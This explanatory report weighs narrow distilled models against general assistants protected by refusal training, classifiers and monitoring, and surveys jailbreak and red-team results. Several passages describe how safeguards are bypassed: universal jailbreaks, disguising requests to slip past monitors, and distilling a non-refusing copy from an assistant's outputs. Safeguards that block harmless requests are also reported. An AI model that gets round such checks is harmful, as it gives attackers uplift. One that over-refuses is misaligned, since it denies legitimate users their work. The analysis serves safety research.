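# Deploying narrow student models instead of general assistants as a safeguard against misuse

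## What is being compared: a specialist that cannot help and an assistant that will not

One proposed safeguard against the misuse of AI is to distill small, narrow models from a large general one and release only the narrow ones. Developers of the most capable language models mostly offer them as general assistants. Some of what makes an assistant useful to a biologist or a network engineer would also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so developers train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it. Under the proposed alternative, the developer would keep the general model inside the company and use it as the teacher for a set of small specialists, each limited to one job, which the public could use.

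An assistant that refuses still has the dangerous ability, but its training and filters restrict users' access to it. A well-built specialist never had the ability. Which of them gives less help to someone with a hazardous aim is partly an empirical question. With either choice, people with ordinary purposes lose some of what the general model could have done for them.

A developer might distil three students from its general model, for translation, laboratory protocols and code security. The translation student's task is far from any hazard, since the worst it can do within that task is translate dangerous material that the user already has. The laboratory-protocol student drafts and checks step-by-step procedures for experiments. Its task is close to a hazard, because routine and dangerous procedures can require the same skill in planning and troubleshooting. The code-security student finds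 weaknesses in software, and its task is itself hazardous because intruders want to exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. Laboratory protocols and code security are both dual-use tasks, meaning that their legitimate and harmful versions require the same ability.

### How a large model trains a small one

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, such as sentences to translate, then adjusts the student until its outputs on those inputs come close to the teacher's. The student has fewer parameters, so it needs less memory and computation to produce each answer.

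The student usually learns from more than the teacher's final answer. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and in the standard method, which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on distillation for programming tasks, sets out, training shrinks the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. A common measure of that distance gives the quantity to minimise:

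$$L = \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of training inputs, $y$ runs over the possible outputs, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign. The sum is zero when teacher and student agree everywhere on $D$. When translating the English word "bank" in a sentence about a river, the teacher might put 0.9 on the German word for a riverside and 0.1 on the word for a financial institution. The student learns from both numbers, so it also learns how unlikely the wrong reading is.

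Developers usually distil narrow student models to save money. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) observes that running large models at scale is prohibitively expensive. Specialisation is nearly as common a reason. According to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, developers use distillation both to compress models and to fit a general-purpose model to particular language pairs and subject areas. A translation student like the one described above is therefore an ordinary product, and deploying it as a safeguard adds a claim about everything it cannot do.

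That claim depends first on the training data. The sum above runs only over $D$, so it does not directly train the student to match the teacher on any other input. The developer of a laboratory-protocol student decides whether $D$ includes work with dangerous pathogens. If it doesn't, the teacher does not directly teach the student that work.

The second source of narrowness is the student's starting weights, the numbers it holds before distillation begins. A student that starts from random weights learns only from what the developer shows it, but *Beyond FLOPs* notes that more complex tasks require pretrained weights. Pretraining commonly uses broad text, and the student may keep whatever knowledge of chemistry or hacking that text contained. This report calls such leftover hazardous ability residual capability, whether or not the model normally shows it. Asking the student a few questions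 is a poor test for it. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* cites earlier findings that researchers can read correct information out of a large model's internal activity even when the model's answer is wrong. Those findings apply to small students only by analogy, but they are a reason to doubt that a student lacks hazardous knowledge just because its answers don't reveal any.

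The interface comes third. A translation product can consist of one box for the source text and one for the result, and a code-security product can accept only code and return only a list of suspect lines. Such an interface is a scope limit, a measure that makes a model answer only requests within its task, and the model behind it can be a general one. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gives the example of a mathematics chatbot built on OpenAI's general model GPT-3. The application puts each user's question into a template with a few sample questions and answers. One sample question is about politics, and its answer is that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. Shevlane describes the hope that the model will generalise from these samples. The product is narrow, but it still runs on the full GPT-3 model.

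### How developers protect a general assistant

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, lists the usual protections against the misuse of AI for biological weapons in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The first is refusal training. Developers write examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them. They also train it with a reward signal based on judgements of which of several answers is better, made either by people or by another AI system following a written set of principles.

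Safeguard classifiers are models that read the user's request, the assistant's answer or both, and block or flag what looks dangerous. Because they are separate from the assistant, a developer can retrain them without changing it. They miss some dangerous content and also flag harmless content, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that filters can block legitimate scientific questions at a high rate.

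In account monitoring, staff and automated systems look at a user's pattern of requests over time. This can reveal someone gathering the pieces of a weapons project even if no single request would have triggered a filter.

According to the Forum's brief, the weak point of refusal training is that it changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers respond by stacking protections, which helps to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker gets past refusal training one time in ten and past a classifier one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in a hundred gets past both, but if the same attempts defeat both, one in ten does.

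Getting an answer is also not the same as getting help. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a given AI system than with the other means available to that person:

$$U = P(\text{success with the system}) - P(\text{success with other means only})$$

If a beginner would complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 30% of the time with an assistant as well, the assistant's uplift is 20 percentage points. For a trained virologist who succeeds 90% of the time unaided, the same assistant can add at most 10 points. Uplift therefore depends on both the person and the system, and it shrinks as other sources of help improve. A fair comparison of a general assistant and a narrow student requires measuring the assistant's uplift for people who try to jailbreak it, and the student's uplift for people who push it outside its task or use the task itself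 for harm.

### Abilities, behaviour and access

These protections differ in whether they limit what a model can do, what it is willing to do, or who may use it. "Willing" is shorthand for which of its abilities the deployed service will use on request, so it covers the effects of filters as well as the model's training.

The Forum's categories fit this division fairly well. Capability limitation covers the first lever, behavioural alignment and automated detection mostly cover the second, and access control is the third. Monitoring falls under both the second and the third, since a developer can respond to a suspicious account by blocking an answer or closing the account.

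| | What the model can do | What it is willing to do | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow student | Less than the teacher; how much less depends on data and starting weights | Its own task, sometimes with a scope limit to enforce this | Usually anyone |
| Refusing general assistant | Everything it learned | Less than it can, because of refusal training and classifiers | Usually anyone, subject to monitoring |
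| Structured access | Whatever the developer chooses to offer | Can differ from one group of users to another | People and purposes that the developer approves |

The Forum lists distillation under capability limitation, alongside methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of training or try to remove it afterwards. In its brief, the Forum gives the example of a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, and it classes the method as experimental or proposed. The Forum thinks distillation might limit a model more deeply than safety training added at the end. However, it says nobody has established how well these limits stop harmful abilities from being rebuilt, and a developer would have to make and maintain many models to cover the uses of one general model.

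Making a student small is not by itself a useful way to remove its capacity for harm. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, it shared only the smaller versions at first because it believed they were less suited to misuse, such as writing fake news. Shevlane points out that the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, and calls model size a very imprecise control. A good narrow student has to be weak at the hazardous task and strong at its job, which seems attainable for the translation student but nearly contradictory for the code-security student.

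Structured access means offering a model through a controlled service, with rules on who may use it and for what, without handing over its weights. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could either remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Removing the text would deprive every user of the medical knowledge. Vetting customers avoids this, but the developer has to check people and trust the checks. A trusted-access programme, in which vetted users get abilities or answers that the public does not, is one form of structured access.

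Shevlane also insists that limits on use hold only while the user cannot alter or copy the model, which applies to students as much as to assistants. Someone who has the weights of a narrow student can train it further, possibly on the material that the developer left out. Shevlane lists work that treats distillation as a partial defence, because a smaller, simpler model is harder to retrain, though he thinks it is generally difficult to control software on a user's own machine. Keeping the model on the developer's servers does not fully solve the problem either. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) separates distillation that uses the teacher's internals from distillation that uses only its inputs and outputs, and a paying customer has the inputs and outputs. The customer could in principle use those from a general assistant to distil a student that does not refuse,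 which is why Shevlane suggests quotas on how often each user may query a model.

### Drexler's bounded services

The best-known source for the idea of using many specialists in place of one general system is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed what he called comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task and together cover everything people expected of a general agent, including developing new services. Earlier writers on advanced AI had tended to picture a single agent that has its own goals, improves itself and acts in the world at large.

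He expects a bounded system to stay bounded because off-task abilities use up memory and computing time. A developer who optimises hard for one task therefore squeezes them out, much as the design of a race car leaves no room for passengers. He allows that the edge of a system's competence may be fuzzy, but expects abilities far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, to be reliably absent. This reasoning is strongest for a system that needs extra resources for each ability it acquires. A student that starts from pretrained weights already has many off-task abilities, and the developer gains little by removing them.

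Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, sketched how to make such specialists. The paper uses "distillation" in a different sense, to mean compressing an advanced AI system into a compact learner that holds as little knowledge as possible. Developers would then teach each copy of the learner one field, control what information goes in, and put the copy behind a fixed interface that accepts and returns only material from its field. These controls correspond closely to the training data, starting weights and interface of a present-day student. Drexler also warned that people can combine safe components into a risky system, which applies to any developer offering a range of students.

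Both reports argue for narrowness as protection against AI agents that pursue plans of their own, but Drexler does not argue that it protects against malicious users. In his 2019 chapter on the risks of AI services, he treats the services as neutral in their possible applications, says that access to them could give bad actors more power, and looks to other AI services to detect and defend against such people. He counts criminal use among the conventional risks that faster progress makes more urgent. The closest he comes to a safeguard against misuse is a form of monitoring, in which the overseers of a food-production system would notice if it began to call on services for making toxins.

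The difference matters most for translation, Drexler's favourite example of a safe service. Translation maps one text to another and then stops. He argues that a translator could safely have deep knowledge of chemistry, engineering and much else, because applying knowledge to a bounded task does not make a system scheme. That is a reasonable argument if scheming is the danger. But a person who wants the chemistry only needs to extract it from the translator, so the product's safety against misuse depends on how firmly its training and interface restrict it to translating.

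## The arguments: when narrowing should reduce risk and when it should not

A translation model with deep knowledge of chemistry has far more ability than its users need. Computer security avoids this kind of excess through the principle of least privilege, which gives each program and user only the permissions the task requires. If a payroll clerk's password opens only the payroll records, a thief who steals it cannot read the company's contracts. The argument for narrow student models applies the same principle to a model's abilities.

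### Giving a service only the abilities its job needs

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that developers of language models almost never follow least privilege. They usually put one model behind one interface, so a person who wants a recipe and a person who wants to grow a dangerous microbe reach the same weights, even if refusal training leads the model to answer them differently.

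They state the principle as an optimisation problem. For each request $x$ the service chooses a setting $g(x)$, which fixes how much of the model's internal computation can run. The aim is the lowest average setting that still does the work well enough:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x[\text{score}(x)] \ge u_0$$

Here $u_0$ is the quality that the service has to reach. In this design, one component reads the request and chooses $g$, and the model then runs with only part of its weight matrices active. The full weights stay on the server, so the developer can raise $g$ for the next request, but an attacker who fools that component can also get more of the model. With a narrow student, the developer sets the limit once, during training, and no request can raise it.

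*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applies least privilege to groups of users, so that each group would get a model with its own set of capabilities. Vaccine researchers might get a model with virology capabilities but not cybersecurity ones, and the public might get a model with neither. The paper's "gold standard" is to train a separate model for each set of capabilities and leave the unwanted subjects out of its training data. An attacker could then elicit little about those subjects, although one with enough data and computing power could still train the model on them.

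The drawback is that $N$ profiles need $N$ training runs and $N$ deployed models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Roland and colleagues propose instead putting each sensitive subject into its own removable module during a single training run. For five profiles, this cut the training cost to a fifth. They tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small for a general assistant. Cost is less of an obstacle to deploying several narrow students, which are small, than to deploying several large assistants that can each do everything except one subject.

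### Arguing that a model cannot, or that its safeguards hold

Before releasing a model, a developer needs some argument that the release is safe enough. In industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and rail, this is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of safety case for AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". In a control argument, the developer claims only that it is "not capable of X, given existing safeguards". The developer of a narrow student hopes to make an inability argument, while the developer of an assistant that has dangerous abilities but refuses harmful requests has to argue from its safeguards.

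Goemans and colleagues work out what an inability argument about hacking would require. The developer first lists the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious damage. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A model too weak for these attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for each attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The results have to show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next tier of skill.

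The developer of a translation student could plausibly argue that narrowing reduces the risk of misuse because the student does poorly on the test tasks. The same argument would fail for a good code-security student, which would do well on those tasks because finding weaknesses is the job its customers want it to do.

An inability argument also depends on how hard the testers tried to find the ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing a model without its refusal training, and with the extra training, prompting and computing power that a motivated attacker would use. It cites researchers who improved a model's results on a set of security tests by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. It concedes that there is no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough. By its standard, an ability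 is completely removed when restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A student with residual capability would fall well short of this standard.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from an assistant that can give meaningful help towards a large-scale harm, so the inability argument does not apply. The hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long each member needs to get a set of harmful requests answered. The safety case also requires that the requests resemble those of real attackers, that the red team is at least as capable as the novices it stands in for, that the safeguards stay effective for as long as the model is on offer, and that the developer can close a serious gap within a month.

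The last two claims are hard to secure before release, because far more people attack a model afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working throughout deployment. When they simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards using example values, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a month was enough to respond. An attack that needed only a few days of help would not leave the developer that much time.

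An inability argument avoids most of this continuing work, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and lose them as their systems cross dangerous thresholds. A developer whose general model has crossed a threshold could keep that model inside the company and still make the inability argument for the narrow students it sells to the public.

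### A simple model of what an attacker gains

Safeguards and narrowing reduce different terms in a simple model of misuse. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

$$G = p \times \max(0,\ C - B)$$

$G$ is the attacker's expected gain, $p$ is the chance that hazardous help gets through over a campaign of attempts, $C$ is the attacker's chance of succeeding with that help, and $B$ is the chance of succeeding with whatever else the attacker has. The attacker's chance of success rises from $B$ to $C$ if the help gets through and stays at $B$ otherwise. The gain is never negative because the attacker can ignore help that would make success less likely. $G$ is the uplift defined earlier, averaged over the campaigns in which the safeguards hold and those in which they fail.

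| | $p$ | $C$ | $B$ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with safeguards | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Translation student | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Specialist in a dual-use field | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The general assistant has the most dangerous ability, but its safeguards stop 95% of campaigns. The translation student has no safeguards, so $p$ is 1, but an attacker who relied on it would do worse than with other means. The specialist has slightly less dangerous ability than the general assistant, but its safeguards stop few campaigns because a harmful request looks much like its ordinary work. An attacker gains more than 13 times as much from the specialist as from the general assistant.

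Small changes to the numbers can reverse the ranking. If the translation student keeps enough residual capability to raise its $C$ to 0.45, its gain is 0.05, more than double the assistant's. The two gains are equal when the student's $C$ is 0.42. An unguarded student is therefore safer than a well-guarded assistant only if it is almost useless to the attacker, and being weaker than its teacher is not enough. The assistant can also become worse than the specialist if someone publishes a jailbreak that raises its $p$ to 0.7, because its gain then becomes 0.28. Attack tests are needed to estimate $p$ in practice.

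Because $p$ covers a whole campaign, it can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if nobody stops them. A developer that bans users after a few suspicious requests can keep $p$ low even if its filters are imperfect.

The developer does not control $B$, which rises as rival products improve, including models whose weights anyone can download. If $B$ rose to 0.7, the specialist would add nothing and the assistant only 0.005. $B$ and $C$ also differ from person to person, so a product that is useless to a trained virologist could still help a beginner.

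Clymer and colleagues build a more detailed version of the same comparison. Their uplift is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant on offer minus the yearly risk with no assistant. Each risk is the number of attempts in a year, times the damage from a successful one, times the chance of success, averaged over how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards enter as lost time:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

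$Q$ is the number of requests per day that a novice would make of an unprotected assistant, and $E(r)$ is the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers, makes 10 requests a day, and loses 60 days getting past the safeguards. On day 80, that novice has the same chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given on day 20. Many would have given up by then, which the single number $p$ does not show. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

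If a student model really lacks the ability, a user is no more likely to succeed with it than with no assistant, even without safeguards. Safeguards then have no uplift to delay, so $E(r)$ no longer matters.

### A general model without biology, and a guarded one with it

The best worked-out proposal of this kind removes one subject from a general model and leaves the rest. It comes from *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, written by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt starts from the premise that developers may not be able to make models refuse reliably, since a decade of research on adversarial attacks had made only slow progress. He pictures a small team without top experts that would need to ask an AI for advice at least hundreds of times, and possibly thousands.

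The developer first removes biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the general model's training data and checks that the resulting model is weak in the subject. Everyone can use this model. If nobody needs answers about biology, the developer can stop here.

Some customers will need the removed capabilities, so the developer trains a copy of the model on the removed data and offers it as a separate service. Customers must prove their identity, for instance with a passport, which makes it hard to hold several accounts and easier to prosecute offenders. The service costs perhaps five times as much, so people use it only when they have to, and the extra revenue pays for the checks. The model has refusal training, but the plan doesn't depend on it. Several different AI monitors read the questions and answers for signs of weapons work or jailbreaking, and human experts read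 the exchanges that the monitors rate most suspicious. If the experts find either, the developer permanently bans the user and reports any suspected weapons work to the FBI.

The bans allow fairly weak monitors to do the job. Greenblatt supposes that a weapons project takes 100 queries and that the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. If each query is an independent chance of being caught, the chance of catching the user before the project is finished is:

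$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The monitors can do this while sending the experts only one harmless query in a thousand. In the illustrative model, $p$ for this service would be about 0.006. With $C$ at 0.8 and $B$ at 0.4, the expected gain would be about 0.002, about an eighth of the gain from the public assistant with safeguards.

Greenblatt raises the objection that many people might try. Among 200 independent attempts, the expected number that escape detection is $200 \times 0.0059$, or about 1.2, and the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. He proposes that if more than three investigations of suspected weapons projects are open, the developer should either shut down the service or pay for much better monitoring. If the attempts come one after another and the developer catches each in time, this rule takes effect at the fourth, when the chance that one has already escaped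 detection is about 2%. The rule is less useful if many groups start at once. Better monitoring that caught 10% of queries would cut the expected number of undetected attempts among 200 from 1.2 to about 0.005.

The result depends heavily on how much help an attacker needs. With a 5% chance of detecting each query, the developer would catch 79% of projects that needed 30 queries and 40% of those that needed ten. Greenblatt considers the possibility that between one and 30 very good answers would be enough. He doubts that so few answers would help much with bioterrorism, but he isn't a biosecurity expert and says the point may be a crux.

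One objection to the proposal is that it still depends on AI models that attackers can fool. The model that answers questions no longer has to be robust, but the monitors do, at least to some degree. If attackers learned to disguise their requests so that the monitors caught 1% of queries instead of 5%, 37% of projects would get through. Employing people to read everything would avoid the problem but be costly. At 15 seconds per query, a service with a million queries a day would need about 520 people reading full time, whereas one person could skim the most suspicious 0.1% in about four hours. Greenblatt agrees that more robust models would help considerably, but argues that attackers would find it hard to fool several different monitors every time, because the developer would ban them before they could practise. He suggests testing this by having a red team of biologists and AI specialists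 try to submit about 50 dangerous queries without being caught.

That test would also check the weakest assumption in the arithmetic, that the queries are independent. If one attacker in twenty finds a disguise that the monitors never recognise, sending more queries doesn't raise that attacker's risk of being caught, and about 11 of 200 projects succeed instead of one. Requiring identification helps here because it doesn't rely on recognising the request.

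*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, describes the same arrangement, citing Greenblatt and Shlegeris. The public gets a model without a given dangerous ability, and users who pass a review get a model with it through a separate, secured service. The paper also describes an alternative in which everyone uses the full model and a permission check appears when someone tries to use the dangerous ability. This is more convenient and needs only one model, but an attacker who evades detection gets the ability. Under the separate-model design, a public user who gets past every filter still has a model that is weak in biology.

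### Why hacking is harder to split off

Greenblatt doesn't propose a separate service for hacking. He expects the main model will inevitably be capable of cybercrime, though he gives little argument for this. A likely reason is that many customers want a general model to write and repair software, which is a dual-use task. Dangerous biology is easier to separate because most people never ask about it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, estimates from published usage data for Anthropic's assistant that only 0.85% of queries concern pathogens.

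Greenblatt argues that developers can tolerate more leakage in cybercrime than in biology. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that is not far better than they are does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. He suggests that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many. The developer could run cheap monitors on all traffic, have people read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%, and start checking users' identities if the estimated damage grew too large.

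This argument weakens as models improve. If a model could find serious flaws that skilled human teams miss, a few of its answers could help an attacker a great deal, as a few answers might in biology.

Narrowing therefore works best when the hazard lies in a separate body of knowledge that the product doesn't need. The translation student meets this condition and the code-security student does not. The laboratory-protocol student is in between, because its developer can leave out knowledge of dangerous pathogens but not general skill in planning experiments.

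### Objections to narrowing

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) demonstrates that people can split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and take each part to whichever model handles it best. A developer that tests each of its students separately will therefore underestimate $C$, which depends on everything the attacker can use together. But the objection applies at least as strongly to a general assistant that refuses harmful requests, because the difficult parts of a project can look harmless and the most capable model handles them best. A translation student can do very few of these parts, but a company that sold a specialist for every purpose would give attackers help with nearly as many as the general assistant does.

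Wybitul responds to the combination objection by proposing to control who gets the innocent-looking parts. The service would refuse borderline requests unless the user had passed a check suited to the subject. Basic biology would need no check, moderately sensitive topics would need proof of identity, and the most sensitive would need something like a biosafety certificate. He estimates that a one-time identity check would cost under $2 per user. The proposal is untested, and he acknowledges that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also needs. Certificates that exist only in some countries would also shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. Even so, the proposal answers the objection better than narrowing alone, because it doesn't require every component to be harmless.

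A commercial objection is that people pay for breadth. Someone who uses one assistant to draft letters, fix a spreadsheet and explain a medical result will switch to a competitor rather than use three products. The developer then loses the customer without making anyone safer, because attackers can switch too. The best reply is that a developer can remove a subject instead of restricting the model to a single job. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every query about pathogens would inconvenience users in 0.85% of their queries. For comparison, he cites a set of safeguard classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5%. But nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on vaccine researchers, since such queries can be most of their work. A model with one subject removed is also still a general assistant, so this reply gives little reason to replace the assistant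 with a narrow student. Narrow students have a better commercial case where customers want only one task, such as translation.

Taking dangerous abilities away from everyone also takes them from defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI in cybersecurity, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI abilities that organisations' own security teams cannot get. Restrictions cannot keep similar abilities from every adversary, since some will steal models, build their own or use open models that are only slightly behind. If a developer withdraws its student model for code security, the attackers with the most resources may be barely affected, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software loses a way to find its flaws.

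The report proposes differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders better access to AI than attackers. Low-risk abilities would go to everyone, with active help for defenders who lack the staff to adopt them. Riskier abilities would go to vetted groups, such as security researchers and software suppliers, and the most dangerous to a select few. For the most dangerous abilities, the report suggests that developers could derive weaker tools from the powerful system and distribute those more widely. A narrow student could be such a tool if, for example, it explained how to repair a known flaw but was poor at discovering new ones. Under this scheme, some defenders would get much less than others. In the report's example of managed access to a high-risk system, cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators can qualify, but small businesses and the general public cannot, so those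 groups may get only the weaker tool.

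## Attack tests: how well refusals hold and how well models stay on their task

Attack tests estimate how often a product gives hazardous help despite its protections. Testers try to get answers that the developer meant to block and, if the product is meant for one job, they also try to make it do other jobs. The main tests of one-job products all used general models that researchers had instructed or fine-tuned to stay on one task. They therefore measure how well such a limit holds on a model that can do much more.

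Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, the time an expert needs to get past the protections, or the share of harmless requests that the protections block. A success rate on a fixed list of attacks mostly measures resistance to known attacks. Expert time better indicates how hard it is to develop a new attack, but it depends on who the experts are and what access they have.

### How long a bypass takes

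The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models and their safeguards, sometimes before release. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for every question. The testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried, according to Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

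Finding a jailbreak now takes much more effort for the best-protected models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The two figures may describe the same pair of models, since Davies works at UK AISI and 7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes.

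Davies reports that refusals took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers have put most of their effort into a few subjects. More capable models are not much harder to break, since scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer that publishes the weights of a narrow student should therefore not count on refusal training to protect it.

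OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), states that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

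OpenAI reports that, in biology, expert testers got past the model's own refusals with sustained effort, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases. The final configuration blocked every high-severity bypass that these testers had found and verified. This is weak assurance because it covers only bypasses OpenAI already knew about.

An organised criminal group could easily spend six hours finding a jailbreak. The figure is hard to apply to real attackers, though, because the institute's testers are better at this than most people and, unlike ordinary customers, don't risk losing their accounts. But once someone has found the jailbreak, the next person can copy it in minutes.

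### What refusal training and classifiers each stop

OpenAI measures refusal training separately by attacking its models with the production classifiers switched off. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model, refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refused 5.8% and 59%.

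The comparison overstates the progress, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the attacker models aimed their prompts at the older GPT models. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. The absolute numbers are more informative than the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in 17 of the high-risk biology attacks, so its refusal training gave little protection against anyone who knew them. Astra still gave unsafe help on 8.5% of the cyber attacks.

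OpenAI also ran a test in which the attacker could read the model's answers and adjust its approach over several turns. When the attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If an attacker had ten independent tries, each with Astra's 8.5% failure rate, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. Astra did better than earlier models in the multi-turn test, and OpenAI notes that the attackers differed considerably from those used in training.

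Classifiers have often blocked more attacks than refusal training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers should allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, and block help with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86% to 4.4%. The model's own training stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

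This result changed as attackers adapted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that further attack tests on the earlier classifiers found two classes of attack. It also presents a new system that its developers say is more robust and takes less compute to run.

The separation of the layers matters when someone announces a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply to a researcher who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable assistants. Anthropic said its critical safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This is the company's own account, but its reasoning is sound, because a jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would find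 gives no uplift. Anthropic has since published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are and are not meant to stop, and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Outsiders need such a list to tell a failed safeguard from an answer the developer chose to allow.

For Astra, OpenAI combined automated and human attacks on the whole system. One measured part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The internal searches could draw on the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which the company says outsiders cannot see, though the outside testers did get some information about which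 layer had blocked a request. The 2026 tests suggest that bypasses of the strongest assistants still exist but take far more effort to find than they did two years earlier. In the earlier model of misuse, this means $p$ has fallen, but nobody has a precise value for it.

### What the protections cost legitimate users

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computing by 23%, which made the system less practical to deploy. The paper claims that the new version it presents dramatically reduces both.

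An average over all users hides the effect on specialists, as with Wybitul's estimate for pathogen queries. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on a set of biology requests. The system let through 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its classifiers, appropriate answers to harmless biology requests fell less, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

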